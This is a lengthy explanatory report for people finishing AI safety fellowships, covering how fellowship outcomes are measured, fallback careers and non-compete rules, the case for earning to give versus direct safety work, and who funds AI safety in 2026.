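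Single cohorts are too small for a comparison of applicants just above and just below a fellowship's cut-off, so programmes would have to pool their data. Rejected applicants can also get into another fellowship, in which case the comparison measures one programme's effect relative to its rivals. The results apply only to people near the cut-off, so if most of a fellowship's value comes from two or three exceptional people, the study will miss it.

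A check at 18 months could also miss MATS's main intended effect, which is to get people into safety work sooner, because it would not distinguish a fellow who started after three months from a rejected applicant who started after fifteen. The time until a first safety job would be a better measure, and it could be calculated from dated job histories. MATS is preparing an updated impact analysis.

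A retention rate counts every exit equally, but the loss to the field depends partly on whether the employer can hire someone just as good. Replaceability affects the value of a placement just as much. If a junior researcher leaves a post that attracted dozens of qualified applicants, the field may lose a few months of work while a successor settles in. It could lose much more when an experienced mentor leaves.

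Impact Academy has tried to combine several of these considerations into one score. It estimates a fellow's expected career contribution before and after the programme, subtracts the first from the second, and multiplies the difference by its own estimated influence. A fellow who moves from 2 to 10, with an influence of 50%, adds 4 points. The contribution scale runs up to 1,000, so one optimistic judgement can outweigh the scores of a whole cohort. Because the final assessment is at the end of the programme, the score doesn't account for anyone who leaves the field later.

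### Is an exit a failure?

A programme meant to supply researchers has good reason to treat exits as failures. It has spent money and several months of a mentor's attention on each person who leaves, and mentors' time is the field's scarcest resource. The place might also have gone to a rejected applicant who would have stayed. Exits also raise the cost of each fellow who remains in the field. If a hypothetical programme spends $1 million on 20 fellows and four leave, that cost rises from $50,000 to $62,500.

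A fellowship also lets people test whether they enjoy research, which few know until they have done some. It is much better to find out in ten weeks than in the third year of a PhD. A programme that never lost anyone would probably be accepting only people whose careers were already settled. Staying in the field isn't always a success either. One alumnus told MATS that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

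The sorting argument works well for people who leave early because the research didn't suit them, but it fits poorly when someone did good research, applied for jobs for a year and left when the money ran out. Sorting by savings or visa status doesn't help the field find better researchers. A retention rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so programmes would have to ask people why they left before drawing any conclusion about their own performance. The rate also leaves out what people do afterwards, such as donating part of a higher salary.

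### What a good outcome report would publish

A programme could answer most of these doubts by publishing the following for each cohort:

- how many people started, how many finished, and whether the figures include anyone still on an extension
- how staff traced each person, how many they couldn't trace, and the highest and lowest rates those missing people allow
- what everyone was doing at fixed points, such as one, two and three years after the programme, with separate lines for safety jobs, funded independent research, PhDs by subject, capabilities work, unrelated careers and unemployment
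- what they were doing when they applied
- the dates of exits and returns, with the main reason for each
- the same outcomes for applicants who narrowly missed a place, using measures chosen before anyone looked at the data

The fourth item is easy to report but often missing. The University of Michigan School of Information reports that 44% of the graduates it could account for were in a job they had already held during the degree, so readers can see how many of the jobs did not result from the degree. A fellowship could likewise report what share of its fellows already worked in AI safety when they applied.

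Privacy is the main practical obstacle. In a cohort of 15, an entry such as "one person, quantitative finance" would identify that person to the rest of the cohort, so small programmes would need to combine several years of data or publish jointly. Rejected applicants gave their details to apply, not to take part in a study. Thomas-Walters recommends either asking them for fresh consent or documenting a legal basis for using their data, and adding a consent box to future application forms. Kairos is building a shared database of participants and job applicants, also based on consent.

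## What do software engineering, quantitative finance and other jobs offer someone who leaves?

The typical US software developer earns more than twice the annualized MATS stipend, but these jobs are much harder for beginners to get than they were in 2021. Quantitative finance pays some people far more, but it hires very few, and leaving can take most of a year. Teaching and academic work pay less but can leave more time for research.

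### What developers earn

The median US software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The lowest-paid tenth earned less than $82,460 and the highest-paid tenth more than $214,670. The Bureau doesn't break pay down by seniority, but someone in a first job will usually be nearer the bottom of that range. Median pay was higher at software publishers ($164,550) than at firms that design computer systems for clients ($132,050).

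The MATS stipend is equivalent to $60,000 a year, but fellows receive it for only ten weeks, for a total of about $11,500. Even a fairly low-paid developer earns more cash than a fellow, and keeps earning it after the ten weeks end. The stipend doesn't indicate what permanent safety jobs pay, so the advertised salary is a more useful figure for a trainee comparing such a job with a software offer.

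### Is software still an easy fallback?

When rmoehn ran out of grants in 2020, software was the quickest way back to a salary. During the hiring boom that followed, some computer science students received job offers without applying, according to *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). Advice to fall back on software made sense in that market.

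An analysis for the Associated Press puts unemployment among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering at about 7.1%. Graduates in philosophy and art history now have higher employment rates. Part of the reason is that so many students chose computing during the boom. One student at Tulane University sent out hundreds of applications, most of which employers ignored, before someone from a civil engineering firm approached him at a conference.

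*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on young workers. It uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month to compare people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI with people of the same age in less exposed ones. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and rose by about 10% in the other. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other group. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

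That 19% covers software and other exposed occupations, such as customer service. For developers aged 22 to 25, *A proposal* (2026), a blog post on hiring junior engineers, cites a fall of nearly 20% from the peak in late 2022, while the hiring of senior engineers kept growing. It also cites a drop at Anthropic in the junior share of engineers hired, from 27% to 9% since 2025.

AI may not be the main cause of the fall in entry-level hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for occupations' education levels, some of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. In a February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they argue against one rival explanation, that higher interest rates caused the fall. The cause matters little to someone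 who needs a job this winter, but it affects whether junior hiring is likely to recover.

Demand for developers as a whole looks stronger. US software listings have risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 10% more developer jobs in 2035 than in 2025, but that projection covers the whole occupation, and beginners may not qualify for many of the new jobs.

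Another view is that the jobs exist but employers and applicants can't find each other. Chain of Thought's *Is AI taking software engineering jobs?* (2026), a podcast page based on an interview with Daniel Chait, reports that applications have risen 239% since ChatGPT appeared, while 75% fewer reach the point of hire. Chait runs Greenhouse, a recruiting-software company, so he has a commercial reason to see a matching problem. If this view is right, a trainee would do better to seek introductions than to send more applications, which fits the Tulane student's experience.

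Software is therefore still a good fallback for a trainee who worked as an engineer for several years before the fellowship. Someone who went straight from a degree into AI safety would face a competitive job search. Age is only a proxy for experience, so a 32-year-old career-changer with no engineering record would be among the older workers in the payroll study, but an employer may treat that person as a junior.

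Many trainees have trained or tested language models, which gives them an advantage over other beginners because, as Hollingsworth and Forster found, smaller businesses increasingly want people who can help them use AI. Practising algorithm puzzles may now be poor preparation for interviews. According to *A proposal*, Canva replaced its computer science fundamentals round with a compulsory AI-assisted one in 2025.

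People who get hired seem fairly secure so far. The employment gap for young workers opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more lost or left their jobs.

### Traders, researchers and developers

Quantitative finance means trading using mathematical models and software. Researchers look for patterns in market data and test whether a model could profit from them. Traders decide what to buy and sell, or supervise the programs that do it, and manage the risk. Developers build the systems that handle the data and place the orders. Firms divide this work differently, and at some, one person does two of these jobs.

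A trainee who has run careful machine-learning experiments could plausibly get a research job, but will compete with people who have PhDs in mathematics, physics and statistics. Development suits a strong engineer who can write fast and reliable code. Firms hiring junior traders tend to want recent graduates who are quick with probability and comfortable making decisions under pressure. A policy fellow without much mathematics or programming has little chance of getting any of these three jobs, even after an introductory safety course.

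Official pay statistics are not much use for estimating pay in quantitative finance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a median of $135,460 for developers in finance and insurance, almost the same as for developers generally. But that figure combines a small number of trading firms, which have a reputation for very high pay, with banks and insurers.

Hours in quantitative finance are often longer than in ordinary software jobs, and traders in particular have to fit their schedules around market hours. Jobs can also be less secure, since a firm may close a team whose strategy stops making money.

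### Why finance jobs are slow to leave

Someone who resigns normally has to serve a notice period. The employer may put them on garden leave for some or all of it, meaning they stay at home on full pay but can't start another job. A non-compete clause stops them from joining or starting a rival business after the job ends. Deferred pay is money, usually part of a bonus, that the firm holds back for months or years and may cancel if the employee leaves first.

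Some leading hedge funds bar departing portfolio managers from joining a rival for 18 months to two years, and analysts for about a year, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds and banks oppose UK plan to restrict non-compete clauses*. A former trainee in their first finance job would probably face terms closer to the analysts'.

An ordinary non-compete, even a long one, shouldn't prevent a return to AI safety at a nonprofit that studies the oversight of AI agents, because the nonprofit doesn't compete with a hedge fund. Joining an AI company could be harder if the trading firm also develops AI or defines its competitors broadly. Notice periods and garden leave delay the move whatever the new job is.

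Suppose a researcher in London receives an offer from a safety nonprofit in mid-September. The researcher's current contract requires three months' notice, and the firm pays its annual bonus at the end of February to anyone who hasn't resigned. The researcher can start in mid-December by resigning at once, but loses the bonus. Waiting for the bonus means starting in June, and few small organisations can hold a post open that long. A six-month non-compete would delay a move to a rival fund but not to the nonprofit.

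Some contracts may cancel deferred pay only if the person joins a competitor, while others may cancel it whenever the person resigns. Anyone who takes a finance job intending to return to AI safety has reason to check which applies before signing, because under the second kind they could lose deferred pay in whatever year they leave.

### The law in New York, Illinois and the United Kingdom

New York has no general ban on non-competes, and its courts judge them under common law. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a ban in December 2023 after trying to limit it to low and middle earners, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. A bill introduced in 2025 would have exempted people earning $500,000 or more a year. It would also not have affected existing contracts, according to Epstein Becker Green's *New York State Proposes Bill to Ban Noncompetes*. A new version, *An Act to amend the labor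 law* (2026), passed the State Senate this year but never came to a vote in the Assembly, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0921*, an employer can't agree a non-compete with anyone who earns $75,000 a year or less, and the threshold rises to $80,000 on 1 January 2027. This protects few developers, since about nine in ten across the US earn more than that. The rules apply to contracts made since the start of 2022. They also treat a financial penalty for competing as a non-compete (Chmielewski, *Illinois Enacts Law Limiting Non-Compete and Non-Soliciation Provisions with Employees*), so an employer can't avoid the threshold by making a low-paid worker forfeit money.

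In the United Kingdom, a non-compete clause is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) states that these clauses typically last about six months, and that courts would accept more than twelve months only in exceptional circumstances. Employees often obey a clause that a court would reject, partly because they would generally have to pay the employer's legal costs if they lost.

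The British rules may change soon. On 9 October 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-competes but didn't explain how it would work (McCafferty 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). The autumn Budget added little, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. Before the announcement, Lyon (2026) expected the legislation to cover long notice periods too, in *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses*. Covering notice periods would matter more to a returning trainee than banning non-competes, especially if firms respond to a ban by using more garden leave, as Ward-Brennan (2026) predicts in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*.

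California has long banned non-competes, as the Department for Business and Trade mentions in its review of other countries. An engineer at a technology company there can therefore join a direct competitor's safety team, a move that a non-compete might block elsewhere.

### Teaching, data science, consulting and academic work

Data science uses much of the same statistics and programming as AI safety research, and median US pay is $120,230 a year. Information security pays a little more, at $129,180, and is closer to AI safety, since some safety organisations also work on protecting AI systems from theft and attack.

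Teaching offers predictable work and long holidays. A summer break leaves time for a research project and perhaps a short fellowship. Median pay for US college teachers is $85,330. Many college posts require a doctorate, and many schools require a teaching qualification. Leaving in the middle of a term is awkward, so a teacher may have to ask a new employer to wait.

Consulting can give a policy trainee a well-known employer's name and practice writing for decision-makers, but the long hours leave little energy for applications. Academic research in another subject pays poorly but offers a good deal of freedom and leads to a credential, though a PhD takes years to finish.

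In the table, the pay figures are US medians for May 2025 and the other entries are rough generalisations.

| Job | Median pay | Getting in | Hours and security | Leaving again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | $135,980 | Hard for beginners, much easier with experience | Full time; fairly secure once in | Usually a short notice period |
| Quantitative finance | No separate figure | Very selective | Long hours; depends on profits | Notice, garden leave and deferred pay |
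| Data science | $120,230 | Competitive | Much like software | Much like software |
| College teaching | $85,330 | Often needs a doctorate | Long breaks; security depends on the contract | Easiest at the end of a term |
| Consulting | No figure | Selective | Long hours, often with travel | Notice period |
| Academic research | Varies by subject | Needs a place and funding | Flexible hours; temporary contracts | Possible at any time, but may mean abandoning a degree |

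### Six more months of applications, or a job now?

Suppose a hypothetical trainee in a US city has just finished a fellowship. The trainee spends $3,000 a month and has $36,000 in savings, enough for a year. A software company offers a salary of $100,000, or roughly $75,000 after tax. The trainee could instead turn it down and spend six months applying for safety jobs.

| | Take the job | Keep applying |
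|---|---|---|
| Pay after tax over six months | $37,500 | $0 |
| Living costs over six months | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Savings after six months | $55,500 | $18,000 |
| Savings after nine months, if the search fails and a new software job takes three months to find | $65,250 | $9,000 |

The trainee loses $37,500 in pay over the six months. Living costs are the same either way, so they aren't part of the loss. If the search fails, the total loss rises to $56,250.

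Whether that is worth paying depends on how much a full-time search improves the odds. If it gives a 30% chance of a safety job within six months, compared with 15% for someone who applies in the evenings, it costs about $50,600 on average, allowing for the 70% chance of failure. Dividing that by the 15-point gain gives about $340,000 in lost pay for each additional safety job. If a full-time search gave a 60% chance instead, the figure would be $100,000. Both figures leave out any difference in salary between the two careers.

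Applying full-time probably improves a trainee's odds of getting a safety job by less than the extra hours suggest. The applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS could have made 47 such applications in six months of full-time work, or about six at five hours a week. But few trainees could find 47 suitable openings in that time. Beyond a certain point, the free time is most useful for research with someone who could later recommend the trainee, because safety employers rely so heavily on people they trust. A trainee already in a final round has a much better case for waiting than one starting from nothing.

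The calculation also depends on experience. A senior engineer who turns down this offer might find another within a month, which would limit the loss from a failed search to $43,750. A recent graduate might need six months, by which time the savings would be gone.

The trainee could also ask the company for a later start date. A two-month delay would cost $12,500 in pay, but it would keep the offer open and allow time to finish any applications already under way.

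## When is earning to give a sound fallback?

Earning to give is a sound fallback for a trainee who has searched seriously for a safety job without finding one, can get well-paid work that does no harm, and has decided in advance how much to donate and when to resume the search. It is a much weaker reason for turning down a safety job. It also works only if the person follows through on donating, and many people who say they are earning to give donate only a few per cent of their income.

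### The first arguments

The philosopher Peter Unger discussed an idea similar to earning to give in a 1996 book. The oldest full statement Jeff Kaufman could find for *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012) was Brian Tomasik's 2006 essay *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money*. Tomasik starts from replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same job about as well. If an advocacy group hires Alice for a post that ten other people wanted, it turns down someone who would also have done good work, so Alice adds only the difference between them. If she works for a corporation, she takes someone's place there too, but that person would probably have given little to charity. Charities would therefore not have received most of her donations otherwise, and the money may pay for several charity workers.

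William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, made the academic case for earning to give in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who can earn $50,000 a year as a doctor for a charity, or earn $150,000 in a lucrative career and donate $100,000 of it. Her donations could pay for two charity workers. She could also give to the best programmes, which in global health may achieve 60 times as much as the median programme for the same money, and switch causes if the evidence changed. If she turned down the charity job, her replacement might still save nine lives a week, compared with the ten she would have saved.

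MacAskill multiplied these advantages and guessed that a typical graduate would do 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. He assumed that the donations would pay for two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, and that half the benefit of the graduate's own charity work would have happened anyway (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5 = 40).

Most of that advantage disappears for a trainee who would donate to the same kind of organisation they hoped to join. Without the factor of ten, the 40 falls to 4, or to 2 if the trainee can pay for only one researcher. Sophie also has offers for both careers, whereas a trainee looking for a fallback does not. In a follow-up note in *Making Money Making Change*, Tomasik (2014) was no longer sure that jobs were as replaceable as the original argument suggested.

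### Harmful jobs and the collapse of FTX

MacAskill also defended the more controversial claim that donating from a morally questionable job is often better than donating from a harmless one that pays less. If Sophie refuses a job at a petrochemical company, another engineer will take it and the company will emit just as much carbon dioxide. Her taking the job therefore makes nobody worse off, and her donations help some people.

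Critics doubted that donations would outweigh the harm done by some jobs. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog quotes Allen, who claims more than three decades on Wall Street, as saying that people in mortgage securitisation would have to donate more than they had ever made to undo the harm they caused. Tomasik took a middle position on the website Reducing Suffering, arguing that replaceability reduces the harm a worker is responsible for but does not remove it. Tomasik listed work at companies that speed up AI among the jobs whose direct effects might cancel out much of the good done by donations.

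This is a practical problem for trainees because their skills may qualify them for well-paid capabilities work. Someone who discounts the good of a safety job by 80%, because they think a replacement would have done most of it, can discount the harm of a capabilities job in the same way. But the remaining 20% of the harm could still outweigh the good of a donation if the work is as dangerous as many people in AI safety believe.

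Sam Bankman-Fried was the best-known example of earning to give until 2022. He had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated goal of donating his earnings, and the charity 80,000 Hours featured him in its advice. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. In its current guide, *Earning to give*, 80,000 Hours expresses shame at having promoted him. It recommends only jobs that are morally neutral or positive, and advises against harmful ones even for people who think their donations would outweigh the harm.

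That nearly reverses MacAskill's claim about controversial jobs, but it applies less to a trainee who takes an ordinary software job. 80,000 Hours worries most about people trying to become extremely rich, since they have more to protect and more temptation to act unethically. It considers the danger small in regular jobs such as engineering or medicine.

### Advice for a minority

80,000 Hours had become less enthusiastic about earning to give well before FTX failed. In 2015, MacAskill asked the staff what share of altruistic graduates from a good university should aim to earn to give in the long term, if they were open to any career. The four published answers ranged from 10% to 20%. Effective altruism organisations were reporting a greater shortage of talent than of money, a foundation planned to give away several billion dollars, and AI safety research had recently attracted large donors.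 MacAskill also regretted promoting earning to give so heavily at the start, because people remembered it and forgot the rest of the advice.

Wildeford (2015), in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give*, disagreed and suggested a share closer to 50%, or even 80%. According to *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job*, some other readers went too far the other way and concluded that earning to give was a bad option for almost everyone, although 80,000 Hours still considered it best for a substantial number of people.

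None of these percentages came from data, and a trainee can't do much with them. Tomasik's rule on the website Reducing Suffering is more useful. It says that more people should earn to give when good projects lack money, and more should work on projects directly when there are too few good projects to fund. When the two are roughly in balance, each person should do whichever they are better at than other altruists. The answer can therefore differ between causes and change from year to year.

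80,000 Hours says in its current guide that earning to give usually isn't the best way to have an impact, but that it can be for someone who hasn't found a suitable job working directly on an important problem. Many trainees are in that position after a failed job search. In *Have we forgotten about earning to give*, a blogger called Celeste recently complained more generally that too many people want a job in effective altruism when they could do more good by getting very good at something lucrative. But Celeste treats AI safety as a partial exception, because it needs very good people and money can't simply supply them.

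### A first choice, a fallback or a description

People use "earning to give" for three different decisions, and each needs a different justification.

Some people, like Sophie, could work in AI safety but prefer to earn to give. This choice is sound only if their donations achieve more than their work would have, or if they have another good reason to prefer a job outside the field, such as children to support.

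A trainee who plans a fallback sets a deadline, a donation rate and a date for reviewing the decision while still looking for a safety job. The donations don't have to be better than a safety job, because the trainee will make them only if no suitable job turns up. But the plan affects how long to search.

Others take a job outside the field because they need the salary, and later describe it as earning to give. This isn't dishonest if they donate, but they may never have decided how much to give or what would bring them back. A friend can quickly find out whether they have a plan by asking what percentage they will give and when they will start.

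### Comparing a donation with a job

A simple formula makes the first-choice decision easier to think about. It measures both options in researcher-years, meaning one researcher's full-time work for a year:

- Donating adds D × f × q / c researcher-years a year.
- Direct work adds p × (1 − r) researcher-years a year.

D is the yearly donation, and c is the yearly cost of a researcher, including salary and overheads. The share f is the fraction of the donation that pays for work other donors would not have funded. The quality q is how good the funded researcher is relative to the trainee, where 1 means equally good. On the other side of the comparison, p is the trainee's chance of getting a role, and r is the share of the role's value that a replacement would have supplied.

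Suppose, using invented numbers, that D is $60,000, c is $200,000, f is 0.5 and q is 1. The donation then adds 60,000 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 200,000 = 0.15 researcher-years. If the trainee has a definite offer (p = 1) and a replacement would have supplied 80% of the value (r = 0.8), direct work adds 0.2 researcher-years, so taking the job is better. If the trainee has a 50% chance of a role (p = 0.5), direct work adds 0.1 on average, so the donation is better.

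| Invented inputs | Donation | Direct work | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = $60,000, f = 0.5, p = 1, r = 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Direct work |
| The same, but p = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Donation |
| p = 0.5 and r = 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Equal |
| p = 0.5, r = 0.8 and f = 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.10 | Direct work |
| p = 0.5, r = 0.8 and D = $20,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Direct work |
| p = 0.3 and r = 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.18 | Direct work |

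Small changes to the inputs reverse the answer. With a definite offer, the donation catches up if the trainee can give $80,000 a year, if f is two thirds, or if r is 0.85. Nobody can estimate these inputs accurately enough to trust a difference between 0.15 and 0.2.

D is the easiest one to check, and $60,000 is a lot, at 44% of the median US developer's salary. The hypothetical trainee offered $100,000 would have about $75,000 after tax and, after spending $36,000 a year, at most $39,000 to give, before any tax relief. Donating 20% of the salary, the low end of what 80,000 Hours considers typical for earning to give, would add 0.05 researcher-years. An employer match, which some companies offer, would double that.

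However, donations can grow much faster than pay. In Celeste's example, someone with living costs of €45,000 can donate €10,000 from an after-tax income of €55,000, and €55,000 from an income of €100,000. In *A rapid response to Celeste re E2G*, Nottingham replies that young people should consider the impact of their whole career, not just what they can give this year. That can justify donating little in the first years of a job with good prospects. The same reasoning applies equally to a junior safety researcher, whose work should also improve.

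### How replaceable is a junior researcher?

Estimates of r are guesses. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety*, assumed that 30% of a new researcher's contribution would not have happened otherwise (r = 0.7), and called this a judgement call because no measurement existed. The article concludes that someone would have to donate about $5 million a year to global health charities to match an early safety career. As one commenter noticed, this is little help to someone who would donate to AI safety instead. Hazem also no longer stands by all the inputs, after a forecaster found that two were attributed to the wrong source.

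Comparing a new hire only with the runner-up for the job can give the wrong value for r. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, points out that the runner-up takes a job elsewhere, which displaces another person, and so on. Tomasik considers a simple case in which every employer ranks applicants in the same order and the number of posts is fixed. The runner-up then finds work at another organisation, and the person left without a post is the weakest of those who would otherwise have had one. The new hire may therefore add more than a comparison with the runner-up suggests.

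By the same reasoning, a donation can be worth less than it seems. In another of Tomasik's examples, a donation lets organisation X hire Bob, who would otherwise have worked at organisation Y. Bob achieves 1.3 units of value at X and would have achieved 1.0 at Y. Y instead hires Chris, who achieves 0.6 and would otherwise have done nothing for the cause. The donation adds 0.9 units (1.3 + 0.6 − 1.0), not 1.3. If Y can't find anyone like Chris, the donation adds only 0.3.

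Senior posts in AI safety are close to that last case because so few people can fill them. Funding one more senior researcher may mostly move that person from one safety organisation to another. Funding a junior researcher may add more people to the field, but only if someone has time to supervise them. The shortage of supervisors therefore also limits what a trainee's donations can buy.

Competition tends to raise r and lower p for most research posts, but less so for a programme manager's post that attracts only a few qualified people. For someone who meets the requirements, a 30% chance of that job with r at 0.4 is worth 0.18 researcher-years in the table, more than the $60,000 donation. A trainee with organisational skills should therefore apply for such posts before settling on earning to give, even if they originally planned to do research.

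80,000 Hours suggests testing this more directly by asking an organisation whether it would rather have the person's work or their donation. People can't always ask so explicitly, and the organisation will answer for itself, not for the field. But a research director who would clearly prefer $30,000 a year to another junior employee has information about r and c that an applicant can only guess at.

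The formula assumes that all safety research helps. Michael Dickens, commenting on Hazem's article, argues that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to commercialise. If so, paying for such research is no better than doing it. The formula also leaves out what people learn by working in the field, which may include which projects deserve money. Tomasik warns that this knowledge can be worth more than a higher salary, because charities differ more in cost-effectiveness than jobs differ in pay.

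### Without an offer, what is the trainee giving up?

A trainee without an offer who becomes a software engineer gives up the rest of a full-time search that might have led to a safety job, rather than a job already in hand. This is the best argument for earning to give as a fallback, so the main question is how long to search first.

Over five years, with the same invented numbers, a trainee who takes the software job now and donates $60,000 a year adds 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 researcher-years. A trainee who first searches for six months has four and a half years left. They add 4.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 if the search succeeds, and 4.5 × 0.15 = 0.675 if it fails and they start donating. With a 30% chance of success, the average is about 0.74, almost the same as donating from the start. Searching first adds more on average if the chance of success is above one in three.

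If r is 0.5 instead of 0.8, a successful search adds 2.25 researcher-years and is worth trying even with a 5% chance of success. A trainee with an unusual skill should therefore search for longer than one who would be among fifty similar applicants. The case for a long search is weaker if the trainee could apply in the evenings after taking the job, or if there is a real risk of running out of savings.

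The chance of success also changes during the search. If forty applications have led to no interviews, another forty of the same kind probably won't help.

### How much do people give, and for how long?

Kaufman is the usual example of someone who sustained earning to give. According to his *AMA*, he did so as a software engineer from 2009 to 2022 with one short break, and for most of that time he and his wife donated half of their pre-tax income, $2.1 million in total. He then left Google to work on detecting pandemics early. Tomasik spent four years at Microsoft before returning to research. Both treated earning to give as one stage of a career, but people who write about their choices are not a random sample.

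Most people who earn to give donate far less. In a 2020 survey of the effective altruism community, the median respondent who reported earning to give had donated $2,000, or 4.58% of their income. About 30% had given at least a tenth of their income, and about a fifth had given at least $20,000. At the invented values of f, q and c, $2,000 pays for 0.005 researcher-years, or just over one working day.

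This is partly because many respondents were new. Among those who had joined the community between 2009 and 2014, the median donation was about 20% of income. Huw Thomas, analysing the 2017 edition of the survey, suggests that others were investing to give later. A group of 184 people the survey team followed over three editions gave more each year, but people who stop donating may also stop answering surveys.

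The best evidence on whether people keep giving comes from Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income for life. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) found that only about 30% of pledgers were recording donations on its platform five years after they started. Pledgers don't have to record what they give, but surveys of those who didn't found no clear sign that most were donating. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that people drop out faster than previously estimated, although those who stay give more over time.

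Whitfield estimated that the average pledger donates about $100,000 between signing and retirement. That would pay for half a researcher-year, before any allowance for f. Few of these people chose their job for the pay, so someone who did may well give more. Even so, a trainee who plans to donate $60,000 a year for a decade is planning something unusual.

If people make only half of their planned donations, the 0.15 in the example becomes 0.075, which is below the 0.1 from a 50% chance of a safety job. A fair comparison would discount the 0.1 similarly, since people leave safety jobs too.

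### Making the plan before it is needed

A short post on the EA Forum's *Effective giving* page explains that donations lapse because people who earn to give have to keep deciding to donate, usually among people who find it odd. People who work directly on a problem contribute by going to work, where their colleagues share their values. MacAskill recognised this risk in 2013 and proposed announcing the plan to donate so publicly that abandoning it would be embarrassing, or signing a legally binding deed.

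People don't always keep public promises to give. Of the original Giving Pledge signatories who have died, only 36% met their commitment to give away half their wealth, according to a figure repeated in another EA Forum post. A standing payment on payday is more modest, but it removes the need to decide every month. Starting with a temporary trial pledge may also help. Giving What We Can found that people who did this before taking the 10% pledge were much more likely to continue. They may have been more committed from the start, but a trial carries little risk.

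Tomasik suggests a donor-advised fund, an account that gives a tax deduction now and holds money that must eventually go to charity. This protects the donation from a change of heart, but it has a serious drawback for anyone who hopes to return to AI safety, because they can't use the money to pay rent during a later fellowship or job search.

Saving the first year's surplus may be better than donating it. If the hypothetical trainee with $36,000 in the bank and $75,000 of after-tax pay took a year off for independent research, they would use up the savings and forgo $39,000 in possible donations. Those two sums, $75,000 in total, would fund about 0.19 researcher-years at the invented values. The year off is worth more if the trainee's research would be at least a fifth as valuable as the funded researcher's. That is plausible for someone with a good project and a mentor, but much less so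 for a beginner working alone.

A workable plan for this trainee might set the end of June as the deadline for a full-time search, with an extension only for a final-round interview. The trainee would then take the software job and donate 5% of the salary until savings covered a year's living costs, and 20% after that. Each January they would spend a weekend checking vacancies and asking two former mentors whether it was worth applying again.

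The review date matters because a comfortable salary makes it easy to put off looking for safety work. Tomasik believes it is usually easier to move from business to activism than the reverse, but the contacts that safety employers rely on may fade. The trainee could also name a few events that would prompt an earlier review, such as an invitation from a former mentor or a new safety team in the same city.

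## How much does one more private donor add to AI safety in 2026?

A private donor who gives to a well-known AI safety organisation in 2026 probably adds little, because a few large funders would pay for most of the same work anyway. The same sum can add much more if it funds a good project that those funders have refused, overlooked or not yet assessed. Such projects exist but are hard to find, and some other projects have no funder because they are bad.

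A marginal donation is one more donation on top of the funding that would exist anyway. The share of it that pays for work no other donor would have funded (f in the comparison with direct work) can be close to 0 for one recipient and close to 1 for another.

### Who pays for AI safety now

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025. Manifund, a platform where people post funding proposals in public, describes many of its figures as best guesses. Some money appears twice because funders give through one another.

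| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and Cari Tuna | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
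| Astralis Foundation | Pool of more than a dozen donors | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Funded by Jaan Tallinn, joined this year by Moskovitz | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Joint funding rounds for several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fund for urgent gaps, with several donors | About $15 million | $40 million |
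| Five smaller funders | Schmidt Sciences, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund | About $17 million | About $53 million |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The organisation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher because it includes everything in two of Coefficient's funds.

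The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is much less certain. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that the foundation had pledged to grant $1 billion within a year, but that sum covers all its programmes, including medical research. By June it was finalising more than $130 million for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and young people's use of AI as well as the safety of models. By November it had not published a list of recipients.

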